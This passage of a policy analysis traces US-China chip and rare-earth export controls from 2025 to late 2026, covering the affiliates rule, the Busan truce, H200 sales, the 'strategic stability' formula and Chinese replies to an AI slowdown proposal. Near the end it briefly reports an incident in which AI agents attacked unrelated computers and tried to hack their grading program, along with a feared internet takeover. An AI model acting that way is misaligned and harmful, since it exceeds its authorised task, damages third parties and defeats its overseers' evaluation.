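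A government that gives up a control in exchange for minerals may still believe that the control protects its security, because a shortage of magnets is also a danger. The payment is harder to defend this way, since a chip has the same military uses whether or not the Treasury receives 15 percent of its price. Either officials thought the H20 posed little risk, in which case the April ban had gone too far, or they accepted a real risk for money.

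Cui called the payment an export tax on China that Chinese buyers would end up paying, although how much Nvidia could pass on would depend on how badly they wanted the chip. He also noticed that Chinese officials, who had at first hoped for looser controls, began in July and August to worry more about the security of American chips and about protecting Chinese manufacturers from them. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20.

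American politicians had given Beijing reasons for this change. Members of Congress were promoting a bill that, as Cui described it, would require exported chips to contain tracking systems and a means of disabling them remotely. On 25 August Moolenaar, the committee chairman, proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which Washington would let Nvidia sell China chips only slightly better than the best Chinese ones and would keep China's total computing capacity below 10 percent of America's. As Chinese chips improved, China could buy better American ones, but each new import would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. The administration had not adopted the proposal, but to Chinese readers who already suspected that chip sales were meant to keep China dependent, it was an unusually clear statement of that aim from a senior legislator.

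Some Chinese scholars concluded that Washington was changing its methods but not its aim. Huang and Guo (2025) wrote in *Future tech competition* that the United States was moving from blocking technology to dominating markets. They cited deals that followed Trump's visit to the Gulf in May, including 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for a Saudi company and a plan to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. They argued that such sales would tie Gulf money to American technology and discourage investment in Chinese alternatives.

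Their argument is hard to refute because it can explain both a ban and a sale as attempts to hold China back. It is more persuasive about chip sales to the Gulf than about sales to China. Gulf sales compete with Huawei abroad and give Chinese developers little, whereas H20 sales give those developers computing power they would otherwise lack.

### How the affiliates rule worked

The two governments met again in Stockholm in July and in Madrid on 14 and 15 September. Washington added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List two days before the Madrid talks and 11 more the day after they ended. On 29 September it issued a much broader measure, the affiliates rule. Until then, a listing covered a company and its branches but not its separate subsidiaries, unless they were also listed by name. The new rule automatically applied the same restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by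 listed ones.

The Federal Register (2025), the American government's official journal, gives an example with four companies:

- Company A is on the Entity List and owns 35 percent of Company C.
- Company B is also on the list and owns 15 percent of Company C.
- Company C is not on the list and owns 50 percent of Company D.
- Company D is not on the list either.

A and B together own exactly 50 percent of C, so the rule covers C even though neither owns half by itself. If officials treat A more strictly than B, C gets the stricter treatment, and would even if A held only the 15 percent stake.

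The rule then covers D, because C now counts as a restricted company and owns half of D. Through C, A has a 17.5 percent interest in D and B has 7.5 percent. A supplier must treat D as if it were listed, even though listed companies have a combined interest of only 25 percent in it. The rule would also cover another company half owned by D, where the listed interest would be 12.5 percent.

If B's stake in C fell to 14 percent, the total would be 49 percent and the rule would cover neither C nor D. The supplier would still have to investigate, because the department treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign. A supplier that could not determine the ownership had to resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or find an exemption. It could also be liable for an honest mistake.

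### The case for the rule and the Chinese complaint

The United States justified the rule as a way to stop evasion, because a listed company could buy through a new subsidiary until officials noticed and listed that one too. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau, said the bureau was "closing the loopholes", according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). The Treasury had long applied a 50 percent test in its financial sanctions, so many exporters already had to check who owned their customers. A congressional report had discussed the idea for the rule in January 2024, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, so Washington did not devise it to disrupt the Madrid talks.

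This is a good argument against companies that create subsidiaries to avoid the rules, but a weaker one against a business that existed long before its owner was listed and has never passed anything on. The Entity List is supposed to rest on specific facts about each organisation, and the new rule replaced those facts with an ownership percentage. Such a business could ask for an exemption, but the government committee that runs the list can add an entry by majority vote and must be unanimous to remove or change one.

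According to Cui, the number of Chinese organisations under restriction rose from about 1,100 to many thousands. The bureau expected a much smaller effect on its own work, and later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications. Both figures could be right, since many affiliates may never buy American goods and some suppliers would drop a customer they were unsure about rather than apply for a licence.

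China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely malicious in nature". The complaint that it broke a recent understanding depends on whether the two sides had agreed to introduce no new restrictions during negotiations. Cui writes that experts disagreed about this, and he doesn't settle the question. He himself objects that the United States kept introducing new measures just after the two sides had agreed on something, and he counts about 20 such measures between the Madrid talks and 9 October.

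He proposed three procedures from trade negotiations to prevent this. Neither side would add restrictions before or during talks (a standstill), both would reduce existing ones as the talks progressed (a rollback), and neither would undo the result afterwards (a ratchet). His proposal is more useful than the accusation of a broken promise because it would give both governments a written standard. It would also have prevented Washington from closing loopholes during the talks, and the companies using those loopholes would have known they would stay open.

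### China's rare-earth controls

On 9 October, ten days after the affiliates rule, China's commerce ministry issued seven announcements. One added 14 American organisations to its unreliable entity list, which bars them from trading with China or investing there. Others required export licences for more rare earths, the equipment and technology for processing them, superhard materials, and certain lithium batteries and graphite.

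The seventh announcement applied Chinese rules to goods made abroad. From 1 December, a foreign manufacturer would need Chinese permission to export certain products if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A $50 magnet would need permission if it contained five cents' worth of those materials. Some goods made with Chinese technology but without Chinese materials would also need permission. The announcement included a 50 percent ownership rule like the American one.

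Cui defended these measures as a response in kind, and most of the methods were indeed American. He also called them restrained. China controlled about 900 items to America's 3,000 or more, and its list of restricted foreign organisations had 82 names. Those totals understate the effect of the October controls, because a single material can matter more than hundreds of other items if few other countries produce it. An American critic whom Cui quotes argued that an equivalent American measure would have to require a licence for every chip made anywhere with American technology. Cui asked in reply whether Americans would have preferred a Chinese system that singled out the United States, as the American system singles out China.

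A senior American official told the Financial Times that nobody could have drafted rules as complicated as the October controls in two weeks. Cui agreed that China had been preparing for years, and cited a 2019 party decision, a 2020 law and regulations that took effect in December 2024. So the affiliates rule was not the only cause of the controls, though it may well explain their timing. American officials had been considering the affiliates rule long before they issued it. When both governments keep measures in reserve, a new restriction soon after a meeting is poor evidence that either negotiated in bad faith.

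The US trade representative said China's October controls had surprised him, while Chinese officials said they had told Washington in advance through a channel for export control talks. Cui thought both statements were true and that American departments had failed to share the information with each other.

### What each side suspended

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the controls brought the two governments back to negotiations in Kuala Lumpur in late October, under the threat of a 100 percent American tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and approved the resulting deal. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) described it mainly as matching one-year suspensions. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule, and China would suspend the controls announced on 9 October. Each would also suspend its port measures against the other's ships. The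 United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and kept a further 24 points suspended, and China adjusted its tariffs in return.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China would issue general licences, which allow repeated exports, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It describes this as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". The Chinese account contains no such promise. A government that issues general licences can also withdraw them, so the controls still existed even if goods were moving freely.

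Both governments made their suspensions temporary. Under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted. China's commerce ministry called the pause "an important step", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025), and said the two sides would discuss what should happen after the year ended.

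They had not settled that by the autumn of 2026 and agreed to extend the truce by two months. China said the extension would give the two sides room to review what each had done and consider how to advance, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Washington implemented its part through BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's extensions appear in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), and in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The table gives the status of the main export restrictions in early December 2026.

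| Measure | First suspension | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls of 9 October 2025 | One year from November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | November 2025 to 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
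| China's measures against 16 US organisations on its export control list and 11 on its unreliable entity list | Already suspended when the truce came up for renewal in November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

Even with the controls suspended, Chinese exporters must still apply for permission to export to the 16 organisations on the export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China also kept its ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users. Neither government's account of Busan mentions any change to the US chip controls of 2022 to 2024, the Chinese companies already on the Entity List or the Ascend guidance.

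### Whether the countermeasures worked

Events in 2025 seemed to show that countermeasures could win American restraint where reminders of past promises had not. Chinese officials had cited the "five noes" for years without getting any chip controls lifted. After China restricted rare earth exports that year, Washington negotiated over export controls in London and then suspended a new one in Busan. Cui said the purpose of Chinese retaliation was to deter further harm.

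The evidence supports a narrower version of this lesson. In London, the United States mostly reversed measures it had imposed in the previous few weeks, partly in response to China's own controls. In Busan, each side withdrew measures that were about a month old. China had shown that it could get a recent restriction suspended, but the older and more important ones remained in place. It is also unclear how much China's rare earth controls contributed to the release of the H20, since Nvidia was lobbying for the same decision and Washington stood to collect part of the revenue.

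Countermeasures did not always work either. China's December 2024 ban on gallium and other materials did not prevent the listings of March 2025. Rare earths may have been more effective because American manufacturers had fewer ways to replace them. If so, the lesson applies only to a few materials.

The Busan truce also did not stop Washington from adding other kinds of controls. It suspended one American rule without promising a general standstill, so the remote-access rule of November 2026 did not break any of its published terms. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November but a week later extended its suspension of the minerals ban. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, described the extension as a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". Beijing may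 also have judged that reviving the ban would hurt China more than the new rule did. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts counted the chip curbs among the main threats to the détente.

### Whether restraint under pressure shows good intentions

Suspending the affiliates rule was a real concession, because officials had said the rule closed a loophole that harmed American security. But Beijing could infer little from the suspension about why Washington had imposed the rule. Whether Washington wanted only to protect its security or to hold China back, it had good reason to pause the rule in exchange for rare earths, because American factories could not run without the magnets made from them.

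Pressure can make a government's decision to suspend a rule much weaker evidence that the government is benign. Suppose 100 benign governments and 100 hostile ones all face a cut in rare earth supplies, and 90 of the benign governments and 80 of the hostile ones suspend the rule. Benign governments then account for 90 of the 170 suspensions, or 53 percent, so an observer who began with even odds has learned almost nothing. Now suppose there is no pressure, and 50 benign governments and 10 hostile ones suspend the rule. Benign governments then account for 50 of the 60 suspensions, or 83 percent.

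The US suspension counts against the most pessimistic Chinese view, that Washington would accept any loss to hold China back, because in October 2025 Washington put access to minerals first. Beijing can deter a government whose hostile aims are limited, and it might reasonably value that ability more than another assurance. Americans likewise cannot infer much goodwill from China's suspension of its rare-earth controls, which Beijing granted under the threat of a 100 percent tariff.

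US restraint that depends on Chinese pressure is likely to last only as long as the pressure does. On the same trip to Asia, Trump signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. If these eventually free American manufacturers from Chinese suppliers, Washington could restore the affiliates rule with much less economic harm. If it left the rule suspended anyway, Beijing would have better evidence of American intentions than the Busan truce provided.

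## December 2025 to August 2026: Nvidia chip sales and the "strategic stability" formula

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan summit, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25 percent of the revenue. This loosened one of the older chip controls that the truce had left in place. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

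### The terms of the sale

The Commerce Department wrote the decision into its rules on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed refusal for such chips. They would now judge applications case by case if a chip's processing score was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The first limit is more than four times the threshold of 4,800 that the department had used since 2022. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must certify, among other things, that:

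- sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity needed for them;
- total shipments of the model to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples of each shipment in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

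If American customers had bought a million H200s, for example, China could import at most half a million. The limit would stop rising once American companies switched to newer chips.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that Trump also imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of similar chips the day before the rule took effect. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing, so the duty is presumably how the government collects its share.

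Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule's conditions are also meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's in a way that harms American security. Washington was therefore still trying to stay ahead, but its method was closer to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022, which let China buy good technology some distance behind the best.

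### A trap or a crumbling fence

Many Chinese commentators thought the offer was a trap. Hu Xijin, the former editor of Global Times, called it a 阳谋 (*yangmou*), or "strategy in plain sight", according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy*. The target can see what is happening and still have good reasons to go along with it. Hu thought Washington wanted Chinese companies to keep using American chips until they depended on them.

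According to this argument, a company that buys Nvidia chips also builds its AI systems around Nvidia's software. It spends money that could have gone to Huawei or another Chinese designer, which needs customers to fund its next chip and find the faults in its current one. After a few years, the Chinese alternatives are weaker than they would have been, and switching to them is expensive. A new American ban would then do more damage than the one Trump had just lifted. The US ban on sales to ZTE in 2018 gave reason to take that possibility seriously.

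Statements by American officials supported this argument. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, had publicly backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. Four days after the announcement, he said that China had figured out the strategy and that "they're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

They had other objections. In *Security woes may loom over H200 in China*, Ma (2025) reported in China Daily that cybersecurity worries might reduce demand. A commentator quoted in Asia Times warned of "technological lock-in" and called the 25 percent share a tax on Chinese buyers, which is how Cui Fan had described the H20 payment.

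Other Chinese observers thought that Washington was giving way. The Star reports that some speculated the "small yard, high fence" was starting to crumble. Caixin's *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) called the approval a diplomatic victory for China and presented it as another trade of American chips for Chinese rare earths. If that is right, Washington was willing to sell chips in exchange for rare earths, and China could hope to buy more. But the evidence for such a trade is thin, because neither government's account of Busan mentioned the H200, and Nvidia had its own reasons to lobby for the sale.

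Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who had criticised Biden's policy of competition in 2022, described a "tiered high wall" around a yard that might not shrink, and rejected the idea that the fence was falling. He expected Washington to block the best technology, sell whatever was controllable and profitable, and become more volatile in its decisions. His description fits the January rule better than the other two do, because the rule opened one tier and left the tier above it closed.

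The trap theory identifies a real motive but makes American policy look more coherent than it was. A seller who wants customers to become dependent should make the product cheap and the supply reliable. The American terms raised the cost, capped the volume and left each sale to officials' discretion. By early February the State Department was holding up licences and pressing for tighter conditions, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy*. The policy looks more like a compromise between officials who wanted to sell and officials who did not. Chinese buyers had reason for caution either way, because the dispute in Washington made the supply as unsafe to rely on as a deliberate trap would have.

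### Beijing limits the purchases

The Chinese government said very little. The foreign ministry's whole reply on 9 December, printed in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, was that it had noticed the reports and that China favoured mutual benefit through cooperation. Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that regulators were already discussing how to permit only limited access. The regulators later considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order.

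By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The department's latest approvals to buy advanced chips included one for a unit of ZTE, a company it had nearly put out of business eight years earlier.

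The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s of the 100,000 that Washington allowed each to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, and told them they could use Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. It adds that China's economic planning agency must approve every purchase and that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers.

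Chinese officials had reason to ration the chip instead of refusing it, since a small supply gave both the country's leading AI companies and its security officials part of what they wanted. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that the companies wanted the computing power for work that domestic chips could not yet do. Security officials would accept American chips only as a stopgap.

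The episode is evidence against a simple version of the American claim, which McGuire had made about the Geneva talks, that Beijing brings up export controls to get American chips. Beijing's limit on H200s in the mainland was now ten times tighter than Washington's for ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, which it could not buy. But its conduct would also make sense if Chinese leaders had decided after 2018 that dependence was dangerous whatever Washington intended.

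### The May summit and the Chinese definition

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and promises to address American concerns about rare earths. The two governments also agreed to set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". Liu (2026) points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that this wording seems to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls.

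For Beijing, the most important political result was an agreement to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (中美建设性战略稳定关系). *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives Xi's four-part definition. Wang Yi explained each part the next day in *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). A strategy note from ShanghaiTech University, *中美元首会晤后大国博弈进入“建设性战略稳定”新阶段* (2026), then set out what each part should mean for American policy.

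| Xi's definition | Wang Yi's explanation | What the ShanghaiTech note expects of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| "positive stability with cooperation as the mainstay" | Neither country can cut the other out or prosper without it | Keep cooperating on climate, drugs and the world economy |
| "healthy stability with competition within proper limits" | Competition must be fair and must not define the relationship | Stop overstretching national security; no unlimited decoupling or unilateral sanctions |
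| "constant stability with manageable differences" | Both sides should keep their policies steady and "honor our words" | Hold regular high-level talks and control crises |
| "lasting stability with expectable peace" | Both sides must respect each other's core interests and right to development | Give markets and supply chains long-term certainty |

The second part shows how far Beijing had moved on the word "competition". It still refused, as it had for years, to let Washington define the relationship that way, but its own definition now gave competition a permanent place, with limits. Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* translates a Zhong Sheng commentary in the People's Daily that explained those limits. The commentary said that competition should resemble athletics, not boxing, and that nobody should seek an advantage by "tying the hands and feet of others". It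 did not name export controls, but the description fits them closely.

### What the White House agreed to

According to the White House fact sheet, the two presidents agreed on "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". The fact sheet does not define the relationship, and the Chinese texts do not include the condition of fairness and reciprocity.

American and Chinese officials have different ideas of stability. In the Cold War, strategic stability meant that neither nuclear power had reason to strike first, and Liu writes that in Washington the term still often implies reducing risk between rivals. That kind of stability is compatible with fierce competition over technology. Shen Yi of Fudan University deliberately widened the idea, arguing that stability between China and the United States also requires technological cooperation to hold together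 and supply chains to keep working. He said that Washington could not talk of stability while stretching national security to cover technology.

The American addition of "reciprocity" also makes US restraint conditional on Chinese conduct. Washington could restrict chip sales in response to a Chinese act it considered unfair and still claim to be honouring the formula. Under Wang Yi's definition, the same restriction could violate China's right to development, which he had made a "bottom line" in Tianjin in 2021. China could also invoke reciprocity, for instance to demand looser chip controls in return for rare earths.

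The ShanghaiTech note argues that if Washington tightened chip controls again, Beijing could accuse it of crossing a line that both governments had confirmed. But it also says that the phrase "fairness and reciprocity" reserves American room for manoeuvre on trade and technology, and it describes the agreement as a minimal overlap in language. If Washington reserved that room, a new control would not clearly break anything it had accepted. Beijing would have to rely on its own definition, which Wang introduced with the words "This is how China understands it".

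Several American analysts nevertheless thought the White House had made a mistake. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* says that the Communist Party governs partly through fixed phrases called 提法 (*tifa*), which carry precise meanings for officials. It predicts that Beijing will use this one to police American behaviour, especially on Taiwan, and suggests that the White House probably mistook it for diplomatic boilerplate. OMFIF's *Trump-Xi Beijing summit raises the question* (2026) traces the idea to the "new type of major-power relationship" that Xi had long promoted and earlier administrations had refused to endorse. It argues that the framework "creates obligations of mutual restraint".

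Pekingnology's *Beijing Did Not Simply “Write the Script”* replies that the Americans adopted the formula knowingly. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had used "strategic stability" months before the summit. Beijing dislikes the Cold War associations of the phrase on its own, so it wanted "constructive" and "relationship" added, and Washington then added its own condition. The article also says that Xi's insistence that the formula is "not a slogan" apparently came from the American side.

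This account explains the wording better, since the texts differ and the American addition was probably deliberate. But it does not address the warning about how Beijing would use the phrase, because a negotiator can understand a formula and still give the other side something to quote. The commerce ministry argued roughly as predicted in November 2026, saying that the remote-access rule departed from the two leaders' consensus.

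An official American document now contained the formula's central phrase, something Beijing never achieved with the "five noes". But the parts that matter most for technology, the limits on competition and the right to development, still appeared only in Chinese texts, as Biden's denial of containment had after Bali and Woodside.

### What the two sides said about AI

Neither the White House fact sheet nor the main Chinese readout mentions AI. The public learned about that topic only from interviews and a later Chinese briefing.

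Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC during the visit that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He promised a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Trump said on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* appeared soon afterwards, Washington had issued no matching statement, and Beijing had given no date for the talks.

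The two descriptions were compatible but had different purposes. The Chinese spokesman said that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance for the common good. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at Fudan University's centre for AI governance approved of Bessent's emphasis because it gave both governments a shared threat and set their own rivalry aside. It could still disadvantage China more, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, which would be hard to reconcile with a strict rule about who may obtain powerful models.

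The Fudan paper was warier of Bessent's other remarks. He said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". The paper concluded that Washington wanted to set global norms. It also claimed that Washington had now publicly accepted China as a peer, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

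China had its own reason to talk. Shortly before the summit, the American company Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model highly capable at cyberattack and defence. Lee writes that Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for restricting access, then began to worry that American companies could build such systems, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. A government with that fear can want safety talks even with a side it distrusts, but it will also want access to the defensive tools. On 14 May, while the presidents were meeting, Anthropic published a report urging Washington to close loopholes in its chip controls. The Fudan authors described this as a call to slow China's AI development.

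### What they said about chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joined Trump's plane in Alaska, which raised expectations of a chip deal, but none followed. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls had not been a major topic. As he left Beijing, Trump first said the H200 "didn't come up", then said it had and that "something could happen on that". He added that China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Rubio defended the remaining limits and said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

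The Chinese texts did not mention chips either. Wang Yi's reference to the right to development implicitly covers the subject, but he did not repeat Xi's direct complaint to Biden at Woodside about export controls. Beijing may have wanted to protect a successful visit. It may also have had less to demand, since its own regulators were blocking the chip that Washington had just licensed.

The Fudan authors called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. H200 sales were an unclear test of American sincerity, however, because either government could stop them. The authors complained that American officials blamed Chinese buyers and ignored the effect of American conditions, such as testing on American soil, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. This complaint was fair in May, but by August, with licences issued and chips in stock, Chinese restrictions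 explained much more of the shortfall. The paper also says that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, so more licences on the same terms would not have satisfied the Fudan authors.

### Expectations before the September meeting

Both governments expected Xi to visit the United States in the autumn, and most analysts expected the meeting in September. The Fudan paper forecast gradual, technical talks on particular problems rather than a general relaxation of export controls by then. Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan, was more hopeful. He thought that fear of losing the Chinese market would force Washington to loosen its technology controls, and that the new formula would win China "time and space" for its development.

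Some Americans thought the United States was using the calm in the same way. A working group of the NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy organisation, judged stability likely because each side found the truce useful for strengthening itself before the next round. The United States would look for other sources of rare earths, while China would try to end its reliance on American technology. In the DigiChina forum, Triolo said the summit's central purpose had been to reaffirm that neither side would take steps the other saw as major escalations, but that the two sides did not appear to have reaffirmed this. He thought the détente would stay fragile unless both presidents restrained hardliners at home.

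Washington did show restraint in one area, its export control listings. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne also reports that the department had held back from listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks. Beijing could observe this restraint without having to trust a promise. But the department reportedly held back to avoid escalating tensions, and Washington could still list the companies after the summit.

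Other parts of the American government were moving in the opposite direction. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit Chinese access to advanced chips through cloud services. Before the May summit, a House committee advanced another bill to align allied controls on chipmaking machines, and the White House science office accused actors, most of them Chinese, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the repealed Diffusion Rule was not worth replacing but promised "future regulatory action" on chips and AI.

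## September to December 2026: Chinese reactions to American calls to slow AI down

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi was due in Washington, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors, and he feared that it would advance faster than people's ability to control it. Second, he was alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI's systems, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

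He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He thought similar calls in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps, which did not have to follow in strict order:

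1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic said it would do this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as they can verify compliance.

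The third step mainly concerned China. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. He therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Amodei believed these measures would slow China and so widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

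An example with invented numbers shows why he wanted both the slowdown and the controls. Suppose the United States starts at 100 on a scale of AI capability and China at 94, and each normally gains one point a month.

| What happens over two years | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 124 | 118 | 6 |
| Only the United States slows, to half speed | 112 | 118 | −6 |
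| Both slow to half speed | 112 | 106 | 6 |
| The United States slows to half speed and controls hold China to a quarter | 112 | 100 | 12 |

If the United States alone slowed down, China would take the lead. Amodei told CBS News that the possibility of China refusing to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Export controls offered a way to resolve it without trusting Beijing. He also held that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead, so a wider lead would allow a longer slowdown.

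The last row is the worst of the four for China, which ends up with the least capable AI and the largest gap. The controls would produce that result whether or not China had agreed to anything. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that if Washington wanted help with safety while restricting China's computing power, Beijing's obvious question was "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

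### A company's proposal and a president's refusal

Amodei could commit only his own company, so his essay was not an American offer of restraint. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, but the government did not. On 13 September Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Two days later House speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

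A private American proposal called for Chinese cooperation, but the US president wanted to win, so Beijing had no US government offer to accept or reject.

### How Beijing replied

A reporter asked about the essay at a regular press conference of China's foreign ministry on 14 September. Guo Jiakun, the spokesman, said that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance. An answer at a briefing is the lowest grade of official protest, but it states the government's position. Guo objected to the hostility towards China and did not say whether China would be willing to slow down.

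Stan also reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", but the quotation may come from another dispute. A few days before the essay appeared, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "malicious" efforts to distil American models. The ministry called that accusation groundless and said Washington was trying to monopolise the AI industry.

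The best-known Chinese reply was a Global Times commentary, which foreign news agencies described as an editorial. It has no official authority, though other Chinese outlets circulated it. The Chinese text, as copied in 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), calls Amodei's plan a "Cold War script" (冷战剧本) for AI. It says he wanted to seize China by the throat (卡脖子) to open up a gap, and only then seek conditional talks about slowing down together. Chinese newspapers made the phrase 卡脖子 popular after the ZTE ban in 2018.

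The commentary describes the proposed restrictions accurately. Its claim about the order of the steps goes further than Amodei's, since he wrote that they could overlap. But he hoped the controls would widen the lead over China during the years he considered most important, so China would probably be further behind by the time any talks produced an agreement.

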